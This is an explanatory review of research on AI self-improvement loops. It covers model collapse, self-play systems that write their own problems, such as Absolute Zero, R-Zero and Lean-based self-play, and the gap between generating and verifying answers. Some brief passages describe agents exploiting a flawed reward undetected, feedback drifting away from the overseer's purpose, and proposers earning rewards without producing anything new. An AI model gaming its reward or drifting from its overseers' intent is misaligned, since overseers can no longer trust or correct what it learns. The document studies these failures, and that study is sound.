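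Under these definitions, computation can create information. Finzi and colleagues prove this for pseudorandom generators, programs that stretch a short random seed into a long string that no fast test can distinguish from random bits. If the seed has $k$ bits and the string has $n$, the time-bounded entropy rises by nearly $n-k$. An observer with unlimited time could work out the seed and would see no increase. The proof assumes such generators exist, which cryptographers believe but haven't proved.

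That theorem is about apparent randomness, which isn't worth learning. The evidence that computation can create structure comes mostly from experiments. In one, the researchers used cellular automata, rows of on-off cells in which a fixed rule updates each cell according to its own state and its two neighbours. They ran three rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the last row from the first:

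- Rule 15 produced repeating patterns. The model learned them quickly and there was little more to learn.
- Rule 30 produced rows that looked random, and the model made no progress.
- Rule 54 produced complicated but partly predictable patterns. The model kept improving as it trained, and the measured epiplexity was high.

All three rules are equally short and took the same computing time. So running a simple program can generate a lot to learn or nothing, depending on the program.

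The theory has limits. The amount of structure that Finzi and colleagues can prove exists in some datasets grows only with the logarithm of the data's size, and real data seem to contain far more. Epiplexity also counts all structure, useful or not, so an improvement loop needs something else to direct it towards the useful kind. The researchers trained models on chess games written with the final board either after the moves or before them. Putting the board first forces the model to work out how the game got there, and this version had higher epiplexity. The model trained on it was much better at estimating which side was ahead, but no better at chess puzzles.

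### Schaul's three conditions

Schaul's paper on closed systems is mainly about where that direction could come from. He imagines an agent learning inside the system while an observer outside judges its performance. The agent can't receive the observer's judgments, so it has to learn from a stand-in, such as a reward function or a critic. Schaul argues that the agent can master any capability this way if the system meets three conditions.

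**Feedback.** The stand-in must give enough information to learn from, without too much noise or delay, and it must keep matching what the observer wants. Reinforcement learning can correct behaviour that earns a low reward, but not the reward itself. If the designers made a mistake in the reward, the agent may learn to exploit it, and nothing in the loop will identify this as a failure.

**Coverage.** The agent's own behaviour determines what it learns from, so it has to keep exploring everything the observer cares about. Accurate feedback doesn't guarantee this, because a critic that always ranks better answers higher doesn't help if the agent never produces them. The observer's test tasks are also usually unknown to the system, so it has to explore widely.

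The agent needs scale, meaning enough memory and computing power. Schaul sets this aside as a temporary problem, because simple learning methods have repeatedly succeeded when researchers gave them more experience and computing power.

Feedback and coverage remain difficult however much computing power is available. In Go, the rules provide feedback and self-play provides coverage, but language has no general equivalent. Schaul judged in 2024 that no existing method of training language models gave feedback good enough for a closed system. Predicting the next word ties a model to real text, but it matches users' needs poorly and can't extend beyond the training data. Human ratings match what people want by definition, but collecting them means the system is no longer closed. Schaul's example of a system that searches for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis avoids most of the feedback problem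 because proof checkers are reliable. It is therefore evidence about mathematics more than about language in general.

For other subjects, he proposes "language games", which are exchanges with fixed rules and a score. Designing one score for everything may be too hard, but designers could give each of many narrow games a reliable score. A "meta-critic" would then decide which games were worth playing, and could do this after seeing the results. This requires less precision than judging every answer, but now the meta-critic has to stay in line with the observer. Schaul leaves open whether a measure such as the agent's rate of learning would be enough.

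Schaul concludes that a closed system could go vastly beyond its initial data, limited only by time and gradual misalignment. This is a claim about possibility, since his position paper has no experiments. Misalignment is also a large limit, because by his own account the feedback can drift away from the observer's purpose and the system can't repair it. A long-running loop might therefore need outside corrections repeatedly. Schaul expects that people who build superhuman AI would want to keep checking and adjusting it anyway.

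### Model collapse

The clearest experimental support for the information argument comes from loops with no feedback, in which each model learns to imitate the previous one. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues reported that indiscriminate training on model-generated content causes irreversible defects in later models. They called this model collapse. Rare kinds of data disappear first, and the output of later models becomes less and less varied.

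A very small model shows how it happens. Suppose a language model uses the word "heron" in a fraction $p$ of its sentences. It writes 100 sentences, and the next model sets its own $p$ to the fraction of those that contain the word. That model then writes 100 sentences, and so on. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) analyses this process, in which

$$100\,p_{k+1} \sim \text{Binomial}(100,\, p_k)$$

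On average $p$ stays the same, since a sample is as likely to err upwards as downwards in expectation. But the variance of a single sentence, $p(1-p)$, measures how much variety the model has left, and this shrinks. Sampling error adds $p_k(1-p_k)/100$ to the expected value of $p_{k+1}^2$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[p_{k+1}(1-p_{k+1})] = p_k(1-p_k)\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{100}\right)$$

The expected variance falls by 1% a generation. After 100 generations, $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, of it remains. If the process continues, every run ends with $p$ at 0 or 1, and the model either never mentions herons or mentions them in every sentence.

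Rare words are at greater risk. If $p$ is 0.01, the chance that none of the first 100 sentences contains the word is about 37%. If that happens, $p$ becomes zero and the word can't return. Larger samples make the loss much slower. With 10,000 sentences per generation, about 99% of the variance remains after 100 generations, but it still shrinks toward zero eventually.

This loop has no equivalent of the rules of Go. How often people write about herons is a fact about the world, so once sampling has distorted the model's estimate of it, no amount of computation will recover the true frequency.

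### What happens if the old data stays

In that example, each generation throws away the data that the last one learned from. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) objected that developers usually keep their old data, and that training sets grow over time. The researchers trained a series of small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on short children's stories. Each model wrote a new set of stories as large as the original set. When the new stories replaced the old ones, each model was worse than the one before at predicting stories like the originals. When the researchers added the new stories to everything already collected, the error stayed level or fell. Part of the fall may have come from the extra training steps that came with a larger dataset.

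They also proved a version of the result for linear regression, which fits a straight line to noisy data. When each round of synthetic data is added to the existing data, the $i$-th round makes up only $1/i$ of the total, so its contribution to the squared error falls to $1/i^2$. These contributions add up to no more than $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64.

| What each new model trains on | Error after $n$ rounds, relative to the first | After 100 rounds |
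|---|---|---|
| Only the newest synthetic data, always the same amount | $n$ | 100 |
| Only the newest synthetic data, in growing amounts | about $1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}$ | about 5.2 |
| The original data and all synthetic data so far | $1 + \frac{1}{4} + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2}$ | about 1.63 |

In the middle row, the error grows without limit even with a bigger dataset, so training has to keep the original data. Doing so prevents a collapse in this setting, but the new synthetic data still makes the model slightly worse, and the error in the bottom row never falls below its starting value. That fits the data processing inequality, since nothing in this loop checks the synthetic data or adds to what the original data contained.

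GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "original" stories in the language experiment. The stories still served as outside data because the small models hadn't written them.

Later papers disagree about how much accumulating data protects against collapse. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that a model trained on the accumulated mix of real and synthetic data can be worse than one trained on the real data alone. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) reviews work on both sides, including an argument that accumulation only delays collapse and that each round may need fresh real data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues themselves found that an image model's error kept rising slowly when data accumulated.

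Some of this disagreement is about what "collapse" means. Gerstgrasser and colleagues mean an error that grows without limit, while others mean a loss of variety or any lasting drop in quality. *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training* (Borkar, 2025) uses a separate term, "degeneration", for what happens when fresh data arrives at every step. A model can lose variety and still have a bounded error, so researchers can disagree about whether the same model has collapsed.

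Recent theoretical papers try to identify what an outside source must supply. *Entropy-Reservoir Bregman Projection* (2025) claims that a flow of entropy from outside is necessary, and almost sufficient, to keep a self-training loop stable. But stability is a weaker goal than improvement. A source of random noise has plenty of entropy but, as Li and colleagues point out, no information about the task. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) proves that the learnable gain from each round can't increase if the model's successive changes keep getting smaller, and that it goes to zero if the changes do. It also explains why external data can raise the gain again. The proof assumes that the changes shrink, so it doesn't show that they must shrink in every closed loop.

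A verifier changes the outcome without adding any new human text. In regression experiments, *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) found that unfiltered retraining diverged, while retraining on data that had passed a verifier settled on what the verifier knew. Li and colleagues express the general case by adding an external signal $S$ to the bound:

$$I(X;Z_{t+1}) \le I(X;Z_t) + I(X;S \mid Z_t)$$

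The last term is the information in the signal that the model doesn't already have. A verifier counts as a signal here even if it is built into the loop, provided it doesn't drift along with the model. The judge that ended up rejecting nearly everything did drift in this way.

### How much outside data a loop needs

Even a loop that needs outside data for ever may need very little of it. Zenil and colleagues consider a simple model in which outside data corrects a share $\alpha_s$ of the remaining error in round $s$. The share of the original error left after $t$ rounds is the product

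$$(1-\alpha_1)(1-\alpha_2)\cdots(1-\alpha_t)$$

Suppose the outside share is 1/2 in the first round, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on. The fraction of the original error left after $t$ rounds is $1/(t+1)$, which is 1% after 99 rounds and continues towards zero. If the share falls faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half its original size. The outside share can therefore shrink towards zero and still correct the model completely, provided it doesn't shrink too fast. This formula leaves out the new sampling errors that real training would add in every round. Even so, a permanent need for outside data doesn't imply a need for a fixed amount per round. If people were the source, their work per round could keep falling without reaching zero.

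### Facts that need an outside signal

The information argument shows only that there are some questions a closed loop can't answer. With enough computing power and a good way to search, a closed loop can find answers that follow from its starting material, such as the best move in a game, the proof of a theorem from given axioms, or the output of a program. But thinking for longer won't settle a question that the starting material leaves open, such as whether a newly found river contains fish.

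Many scientific questions lie in between. Finzi and colleagues note that physical laws might in principle be enough to simulate the processes that produce natural data, but that the simulation would probably take more computing than is available. A chemist who measures a reaction avoids a calculation too large to run. Here an outside signal is necessary in practice, even if the answer was already determined.

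The signal need not come from a person, since a camera could look for the fish. Zenil and colleagues describe an AI scientist that reads instruments, runs experiments and submits its ideas to independent checks. They conclude that such a system could need little human help while staying in contact with the world. In their view, the system needs something that can still prove its current beliefs wrong. People are the obvious source of facts about what people want, but a system could learn a good deal even about that from records of what they do.

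Much of AI research concerns questions that a computer can answer alone. A closed loop can run an experiment to find out whether a new training algorithm gives a lower error on a fixed dataset, because the result depends on the code, the data and the random numbers used. But the resulting model's usefulness next year also depends on what its users ask for, which isn't in the code or the data.

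## Whether a system can set its own problems

A closed loop needs a source of problems to work on. In board games, the opponent in self-play set the challenge, but a language model doing mathematics has no opponent, so developers have usually given it problems that people collected. In 2025, several research groups tried having the model write the problems as well as solve them.

### What DeepSeek-R1-Zero did without

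Developers often teach a pre-trained model to reason by having it imitate step-by-step solutions that people wrote. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek skipped this stage when it trained R1-Zero, because its researchers suspected that human ways of reasoning would keep the model from finding better ones. During training, the model made 16 attempts at each question, and the reward depended only on the final answer and its format. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, the model's average score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average for human competitors.

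DeepSeek still supplied the questions and the answers. The training set held about 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 coding problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. Programs generated some of the puzzles, but the mathematics came from exams and competitions. The researchers left out mathematical proofs because they were hard to check, so the model could practise only on problems that a simple checker could mark.

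DeepSeek also went back to using human demonstrations in its next model, DeepSeek-R1. R1-Zero's output mixed languages and was hard to read, so DeepSeek collected thousands of more readable examples. Human annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a conversational style, another model imitated their rewriting, and people checked the results. DeepSeek didn't need worked solutions to get high scores on these tests, but it still wanted some to make the model pleasant to use.

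### Absolute Zero: Python supplies the answers

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, removed the collected questions as well. They gave one language model two roles, a proposer that writes problems and a solver that attempts them. The proposer writes a short program and an input for it, and Python runs the program to get the output. Suppose the program adds up the digits of a number and the input is 274. The output is 13, and the model can now practise three tasks:

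- given the program and 274, predict the output;
- given the program and 13, find an input that produces it;
- given several inputs and outputs and a short description, write the program.

Python also checks the answers. In the second task, 931 would count as correct because the checker runs the program on the solver's suggested input. A problem enters training only if its program runs without an error, gives the same output twice, and avoids a list of risky software packages.

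The proposer's reward depends on $\bar r$, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1 \\ 1 - \bar r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The researchers tested the trained models on human-written coding and mathematics problems. A 7-billion-parameter model specialised in code raised its average score from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparison model, trained on 57,000 collected problems, scored 48.6. Larger models gained more, with increases of 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. On tasks like those they practised, the smallest model seemed to level off after about 200 training steps, while the larger two kept improving. A Llama model, however, gained less from self-written problems (3.2 points) than from a method that used collected mathematics problems (4.5 points).

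Zhao and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see how much each one mattered. A general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model averaged 46.8 with the full method, 45.4 when they prompted the proposer but never trained it, and 43.3 when they kept only the first of the three tasks. So the task formats, which people designed, contributed more than training the model to propose tasks.

### R-Zero and Self-Questioning Language Models: the model supplies the answers

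Most questions don't come with a program that computes the answer. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, make two copies of one model, a Challenger that writes questions and a Solver that answers them, and train them in turn. The Solver answers each question several times, and its most common answer serves as the correct one. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which builds on R-Zero, gives the Challenger's reward as

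$$r = 1 - 2\left|p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

where $p$ is the share of the Solver's answers that match the most common one. The reward is highest when exactly half of them match.

Huang and colleagues report that a 4-billion-parameter model gained 6.49 points on mathematics benchmarks and 7.54 on general reasoning. They report on the project's website that an 8-billion-parameter model gained only 3.81 points on general reasoning after three rounds. The smaller model gained more on general reasoning, the reverse of the pattern in Absolute Zero, although the larger model may have had less room to improve because it was stronger.

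R-Zero's reward favours questions to which the Solver gives inconsistent answers. The Solver's most common answer is used as the label, but on these questions it is weak evidence of the right answer. A badly worded question can also split the answers in half, and the formula then rewards it as much as a hard one. The labels can therefore get worse as the Challenger gets better at earning its reward.

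Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Questioning Language Models*, start from one prompt that names a topic, such as algebra word problems. The solver makes $N$ attempts at each problem, and $m$ of them give the most common answer. The proposer's reward is all or nothing:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } 1 < m < N \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For programming problems, the proposer writes five unit tests along with the problem and gets its reward if the solver's program passes some but not all of them.

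| Test | Before | After self-play | After rewarding correct format only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit multiplication | 79.1% | 94.8% | 82.6% |
| Linear equations | 44.0% | 60.0% | 55.3% |
| Programming (Codeforces) | 32.0% | 39.1% | Not applicable |

The last column is a control in which the model learned only to present its answers properly. This alone produced about 11 of the 16 points gained on linear equations, so the improvement in algebra itself may have been small. The gain in multiplication looks more reliable. Each self-play figure is the average of the best scores from three runs of 100 training steps, so it can't show a later decline.

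In one of the paper's samples, the proposer wrote 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111, and the solver rounded 3.69 down to 3 and answered 235 instead of about 235.69. If most of its attempts had rounded the same way, the vote would have rewarded the mistake. Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the loop can correct an error the model makes consistently.

### The reward for one problem

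If the solver makes eight attempts at a problem, Absolute Zero can count how many answers are correct, while the other two systems can count only how many agree with each other.

| Eight attempts | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | Self-Questioning Language Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 correct, all answers different | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 4 correct, the others all different | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 correct | 0 | 0 | 0 |

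In the first row, R-Zero's reward isn't zero because one of the eight answers always matches the "most common" one, so $p = 1/8$. If all eight attempts had given the same wrong answer, R-Zero would have treated the problem as too easy and given no reward.

Zhao and colleagues say their reward favours moderate difficulty, but their formula gives 0.875 to a problem the solver gets right once in eight attempts and only 0.5 to one it gets right half the time. R-Zero's formula does give its highest reward to problems the solver gets right half the time.

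### Why the gains level off

A proposer can keep earning rewards without writing anything new. *R-Diverse* (2026) finds that self-written questions can look varied while exercising the same few skills, and that a system may return to old types of question in later rounds. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) observed this stagnation early in R-Zero's training, at about the point where earlier work had found that the Solver stopped improving. It suggests that the cause is that language, unlike games, has no external rule to establish that a question is hard. Chen and colleagues' survey of recursive self-improvement cites a systematic study in which self-play collapsed unless the researchers controlled what entered the training set and tied the reward to something real.

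Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, ran self-play for much longer than earlier projects and tried to stop the decline. They worked in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a program can check. Their method uses three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model that had already trained on Lean:

1. For each target theorem that the loop hasn't yet proved, the Conjecturer writes a simpler, related problem.
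2. The Solver makes eight attempts at every target and every new problem, and Lean checks the proofs.
3. The Guide scores each new problem for how relevant it is to its target and how cleanly it is written.
4. Training updates the Solver using its correct proofs, and the Conjecturer using the product of a difficulty reward and the Guide's score.

The difficulty reward is $1 - s$, where $s$ is the share of the Solver's attempts that succeed, but it is zero if no attempt succeeds or if the problem is among the easiest 30% in its batch. A problem that the Solver proves in four of eight attempts therefore normally earns 0.5 times the Guide's score.

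After about 200 rounds, the model had proved more of the 3,323 target theorems than a related model with 671 billion parameters proved in four attempts at each. But the smaller model had made about 1,600 attempts at each theorem and learned from its successes, so ordinary reinforcement learning on the same targets is a fairer comparison. Bailey and colleagues fitted curves to both runs and estimated that self-play would eventually reach a success rate 7% higher than ordinary reinforcement learning would.

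Without the Guide, the Conjecturer wrote more problems that the Solver could learn from, but the Solver proved fewer target theorems. By the end, more than 80% of the Conjecturer's problems were long chains of alternatives of the form "A or B or C", compared with less than 10% of the target theorems. Removing the Guide lowered the estimated final success rate only slightly, from 67.1% to 65.5%, and the fitted estimates themselves vary by about 1.1 points.

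Leaving the Conjecturer untrained also prevented this decline, but the Solver soon mastered everything the Conjecturer wrote and ran out of useful practice. Updating the proposer made less difference in the shorter 2025 experiments. Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues got 93.4% on multiplication with a proposer they never updated, compared with 94.8% when they updated it every five steps. A fixed proposer may be good enough only for short runs.

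The Solver can also end the process. With a different learning rule, its attempts became so alike that it proved each problem either every time or never. The Conjecturer then received no reward and stopped learning, and self-play did no better than training with the same rule without self-play.

### What people still supplied

| System | Starting model | What people wrote or chose | Source of the answers |
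|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Pre-trained Qwen and Llama models | Three task formats, prompts, safety filter, one trivial seed program | Python |
| R-Zero | Pre-trained models, including Qwen3 | The two roles and the reward rules | The Solver's most common answer |
| Self-Questioning Language Models | Qwen and Llama models already tuned to follow instructions | Topic, prompts, output format | The most common answer, or unit tests by the proposer |
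| Self-guided self-play | A model already trained to write Lean proofs | 3,323 target theorems, the Guide's prompt | Lean |

"Zero data", a phrase in several of these papers' titles, means that nobody collected a set of problems for this stage of training. The models had already been pre-trained on a great deal of human text, and the content of that text affected how much they improved. When Zhao and colleagues applied the same method to two models of equal size, the general-purpose model gained 7 points and the one trained on more code gained 10.2. Other systems with the label need outside material while they run. *Tool-R0* (2026), which trains models to use software tools, starts each round from supplied domain settings, and *Dr. Zero* (2026) depends on an external search engine.

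People also have to write the prompts. Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues write that "we do not eliminate hand-engineering completely" and call this a central limitation. They had to revise their prompts repeatedly to keep the problems on topic and the output readable by a program. To get more variety in algebra, they asked for three problems at a time and kept the last. They suggest that a future system could learn to improve its own prompts. They also had no check on whether the questions were reasonable, relevant or interesting.

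Bailey and colleagues did similar work for the Guide. During a long trial run, they read the generated problems, identified flaws, and changed the prompt so that the Guide would score problems with those flaws lower. The prompt stayed fixed once training began.

Almost everything in the table is therefore a one-off input. A program could produce the problems that people normally have to keep supplying, at least in code, formal mathematics and simple arithmetic. But researchers devised the Guide because earlier loops had stalled. If they have to read the output and devise another fix at each new plateau, people still supply a recurring input in the outer loop.

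### Learnable problems and worthwhile problems

A model could practise longer and longer multiplications indefinitely. With the right number of digits, each problem would be hard enough to teach it something, but the practice would soon stop being worth the computing time. Rewards based on difficulty don't address this. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* makes a similar objection to R-Zero's formula, which measures how uncertain the Solver is but not whether solving the problem would improve the intended skill (tool use, in that paper).

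Bailey and colleagues tested something close to this in a version of their experiment where the Conjecturer no longer saw the unproved theorems and received only the difficulty reward. It wrote many hard but solvable problems, and the Solver learned to prove them. But on the target theorems, this version did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that difficulty alone isn't enough, though a test on other theorems might have found some benefit.

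Researchers in open-ended search had worked on the same difficulty for years, building systems that keep inventing new tasks without a final goal. POET, which Rui Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019, creates obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers by randomly changing existing ones. It discards courses that are too easy or too hard for the current walkers and gives priority to the remaining ones that differ most from earlier courses. It also tests walkers on other courses, in case a skill transfers. Some of its walkers crossed courses that the researchers couldn't solve by training on them directly.

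POET's designers decided which features of a course could vary, such as the width of the gaps and the height of the steps, and the system used those features to measure how different two courses were. A 2020 version needs no list of features. It treats a course as new if the existing walkers rank in a different order on it than on other courses. But a course can be new in this sense without teaching the walkers anything people want them to learn.

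*OMNI* (2023) therefore requires tasks to be interesting as well as learnable, where "interesting" roughly means new enough and worth learning. A language model makes that judgement, because it has learned from its training text what humans find interesting. In the experiments, agents that learned from tasks chosen this way outperformed agents whose tasks were chosen at random or by learning progress alone. A successor, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), also uses language models to write the code for new environments.

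OMNI gets its measure of interest from text that people had already written for other reasons, so no one has to rate each task. It should work best where people have written a lot about what matters. In a new field, the language model has less relevant text to draw on and may rate tasks higher if they resemble old ones.

### Whether usefulness can replace human interest

A system might not need a human sense of what is interesting if it could judge a problem by its usefulness, meaning whether solving it makes later problems easier. Mathematicians often value a lemma for this reason. A loop could measure usefulness from its own training record and learn to predict it.

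The experiments by Bailey and colleagues support part of this idea. Writing problems for particular unproved theorems worked better than writing problems for difficulty alone, and adding the Guide seemed to help a little more. They also found that as the Solver came closer to proving a target, it trained on more of the problems written for it. Those problems may have helped, but we would expect the same pattern if the Solver was simply getting better at that kind of mathematics, making both the practice problems and the target easier to solve.

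The Guide followed a fixed prompt, however, rather than learning from results which problems were useful. Bailey and colleagues think a fixed prompt would probably be inadequate for the hardest problems, because the kind of practice that helps will change as the Solver improves. They propose training the Guide on the loop's history, giving high scores to problems that soon led to a proof of their target, but they haven't tested this.

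Usefulness also has to be for something, and here it was for theorems drawn largely from human mathematics problems, from school to university level. A loop could choose targets that would help it reach later ones, but that leaves open what the last targets are for. Poesia and colleagues (2024) built a system that starts from the axioms of a mathematical theory and makes up its own conjectures to prove. It shows that a loop can begin without human theorems as targets, but not that it would arrive at mathematics people would find valuable.

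People may not need to choose targets often. In the Lean experiment, 3,323 theorems were enough for 6.3 million attempts, about 1,900 per theorem, and the fitted curve levels off with roughly a third of the theorems still unproved. Some of those may be impossible to prove, because a program translated the originals into Lean and may have introduced errors that the researchers' filter missed. The loop couldn't learn to prove the rest, so a longer list of human problems wouldn't obviously have helped it.

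## Whether a system can check its own work

In the experiment by Bailey and colleagues, Lean checked whether each proof was correct. R-Zero had no such checker, so it treated the Solver's most common answer as correct, even on questions where the Solver's attempts disagreed. A loop without an external checker relies on the model's own judgement, which can help only if the model judges answers better than it produces them. The difference between these two abilities is called the generation-verification gap.

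Checking an answer may be easier than finding it. For example, finding the prime factors of 8,633 takes work, but anyone can multiply 89 by 97 to check them. How much an improvement loop can gain from this depends on how often the verifier is wrong and which answers it misjudges.

### Why filtering helps

Suppose a share $p$ of a model's answers is correct. A verifier accepts correct answers with probability $a$ and wrong ones with probability $b$, and the loop trains only on the answers that pass. Of all the answers, a share $pa$ is correct and accepted, and a share $(1-p)b$ is wrong and accepted. The correct share of the kept answers is therefore

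$$p' = \frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}, \qquad\text{or, as odds,}\qquad \frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{a}{b}$$

With $p = 0.3$, $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.2$, this gives $0.27/(0.27+0.14)$, or about 0.66. Even though the verifier lets through a fifth of the wrong answers, the answers it keeps are more than twice as likely to be correct as the model's answers overall.

Only the ratio $a/b$ affects accuracy. If $a = b$, filtering doesn't change the odds, even if the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers. If $b$ is larger than $a$, filtering makes the data less accurate. A very strict verifier with $a = 0.09$ and $b = 0.02$ improves accuracy as much as the one above, but it keeps a tenth as many answers, so the model has to make ten times as many attempts to produce the same amount of data.

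Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this into a measurement. If $J(f)$ is the average score of a model $f$, and $f_g$ is the same model after verifier $g$ has filtered its answers, then

$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J(f_g) - J(f)$$

The gap in the example is 0.36. A model improves itself in this sense when $f$ and $g$ are the same model and the gap is positive.

### Errors that survive every round

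If the next model reproduces the kept answers exactly and the verifier stays the same, each round of the loop multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 4.5, and accuracy approaches 100%. But this assumes that every wrong answer is equally easy to catch.

Suppose instead that 10 of the original 70 wrong answers in every 100 come from a systematic error that the verifier also makes. It accepts these 90% of the time, the same rate as for correct answers, and accepts the other 60 only about 8% of the time. Overall, $b$ is still 0.2, so the first round looks the same.

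| Round | Accuracy, all errors equally detectable | Accuracy, some errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 66% | 66% |
| 2 | 90% | 74% |
| 3 | 98% | 75% |
| Limit | 100% | 75% |

At the start there are three correct answers for every shared error, and that ratio never changes because the verifier treats both alike. Running more rounds or asking the same verifier again can't help. A different verifier could help if it makes different mistakes. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that similarity between the model that answers and the model that checks limits the gains from self-verification.

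### Where models judge better than they answer

Song and colleagues measured the gap in models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. On school arithmetic problems, the medium and large models had a positive gap for at least some ways of asking for a verdict, while the smallest had almost none. On trivia questions, the gap was below one percentage point at every size they reported. That makes sense, because a model that never learned who wrote a book is unlikely to recognise the right name.

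A task that is easy to check in principle can still be too hard for a particular model to check. Checking a completed Sudoku grid is much easier than filling one in, at least for large grids, so every model should have had a gap. On small 4×4 puzzles, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2 answered 8.8% correctly and had a gap of 17 points, but the gap was close to zero for the three smaller versions.

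When the researchers ran the loop repeatedly on arithmetic, the gap shrank almost to nothing within two or three rounds, whatever the model's size. The models got more questions right on the first try, but given many tries, they solved fewer questions than before. Song and colleagues suspect that the verifier rejected rare correct answers and the models settled on wrong ones, which is roughly what we would expect in the case shown in the right-hand column above.

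In further tests that paired different models, a stronger verifier widened the gap, and a stronger answering model narrowed it because its mistakes were harder to spot. A fixed verifier, whether a model or a person, therefore becomes less useful as the system it checks gets better.

### Sharpening

In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) accept that self-training gives a model no new information. They explain the gains as "sharpening", meaning that self-training makes it easier for the model to produce good answers it already contains.

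A model that picks the most likely word at each step can fail to give its most probable complete answer. Suppose the first word has a 60% probability of being A and a 40% probability of being B. After A, six endings are equally likely, and after B, only one ending is possible. The model will start with A and end up with an answer that has a probability of only 10%, while the answer that starts with B has a probability of 40%. Someone who samples many complete answers and compares their probabilities will find the B answer, and can then train the model to give it straight away.

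How much sampling this takes depends on what the researchers call coverage:

$$C = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\pi(y^*\mid x)}\right]$$

Here $\pi(y^* \mid x)$ is the probability that the original model gives its best answer $y^*$ to question $x$. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples from the original model and looks up the probabilities of those samples needs a number of samples at least proportional to $C$. If the best answers have a probability of 1 in 100, $C$ is 100. If the probability is 1 in a billion, $C$ is a billion and sampling is impractical. They also show that a method that explores beyond the original model's usual answers can sometimes succeed with fewer samples.

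"Best" in this theory means most probable. The method works when a model's most probable answers are also correct, and the researchers found that choosing the most probable of 50 samples often raised accuracy. But the most probable answer can be a widespread misconception, and sharpening would then make the model more consistently wrong.

### Self-checking compared with an answer key

In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) trained models on logic puzzles with and without an answer key to find out how much a model loses by marking its own work. In these puzzles, called Knights and Knaves, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie, and the solver must work out who is which from their statements. The puzzles come with exact solutions, so nobody has to mark answers by hand.

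In the self-checking version, the model wrote eight solutions to each puzzle and judged each solution 16 times. A solution counted as correct if enough of the judgements approved it, and as wrong if enough rejected it. Training then made the model favour the approved solutions over the rejected ones. In another version, the model criticised its solutions and revised them over several turns. The training puzzles had two or three people, and the test puzzles had two to eight.

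| Model | Before training | Self-checking | Self-checking with revision | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 7.8% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 31.0% | 40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 47.5% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 17.3% | 19.4% | 19.4% | 30.6% |

For the Gemma models, the self-checking column shows the best of four approval thresholds, so it slightly overstates how well self-checking works. Even so, self-checking gave the 4-billion-parameter model more than half of the benefit of an answer key, and gave the 12-billion-parameter model with revision most of it.

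The researchers also measured $a$ and $b$ directly, on 50 correct and 50 incorrect solutions. The 4-billion-parameter model accepted 26 correct and 21 incorrect solutions, so $a/b$ was only 1.24. After one round of training it accepted 31 correct and 9 incorrect ones, and the ratio rose to 3.4. Its judgement had improved along with its answers, but the simple calculation assumes that the verifier stays fixed. The smallest model initially accepted 16 correct and 15 incorrect solutions, a ratio of 1.07, and it gained almost nothing from checking its own work.

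But the better judgement didn't make self-checking as effective as using the answer key. After a second stage of training on harder puzzles, the 4-billion-parameter model reached 44.8% when that stage used self-checking and 53.3% when it used the answer key.

Qi and colleagues also counted how many puzzles the model could solve at least once in 32 attempts. Over three rounds of self-checking, that share rose only from 78.0% to 78.8%, while accuracy on a single attempt rose from 31.0% to 44.1%. As the sharpening account predicts, the model became more reliable on puzzles it could already sometimes solve but hardly extended its range.

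Revision can also make solutions worse. Out of 100 solutions, one round of revision corrected 27 and spoiled 12 that had been right. For the smallest model, revision spoiled about as many solutions as it corrected. The survey by Yang and colleagues also reports that models can get worse when they correct themselves without outside feedback, although developers can train them to do it better.

### How far stricter checking can go

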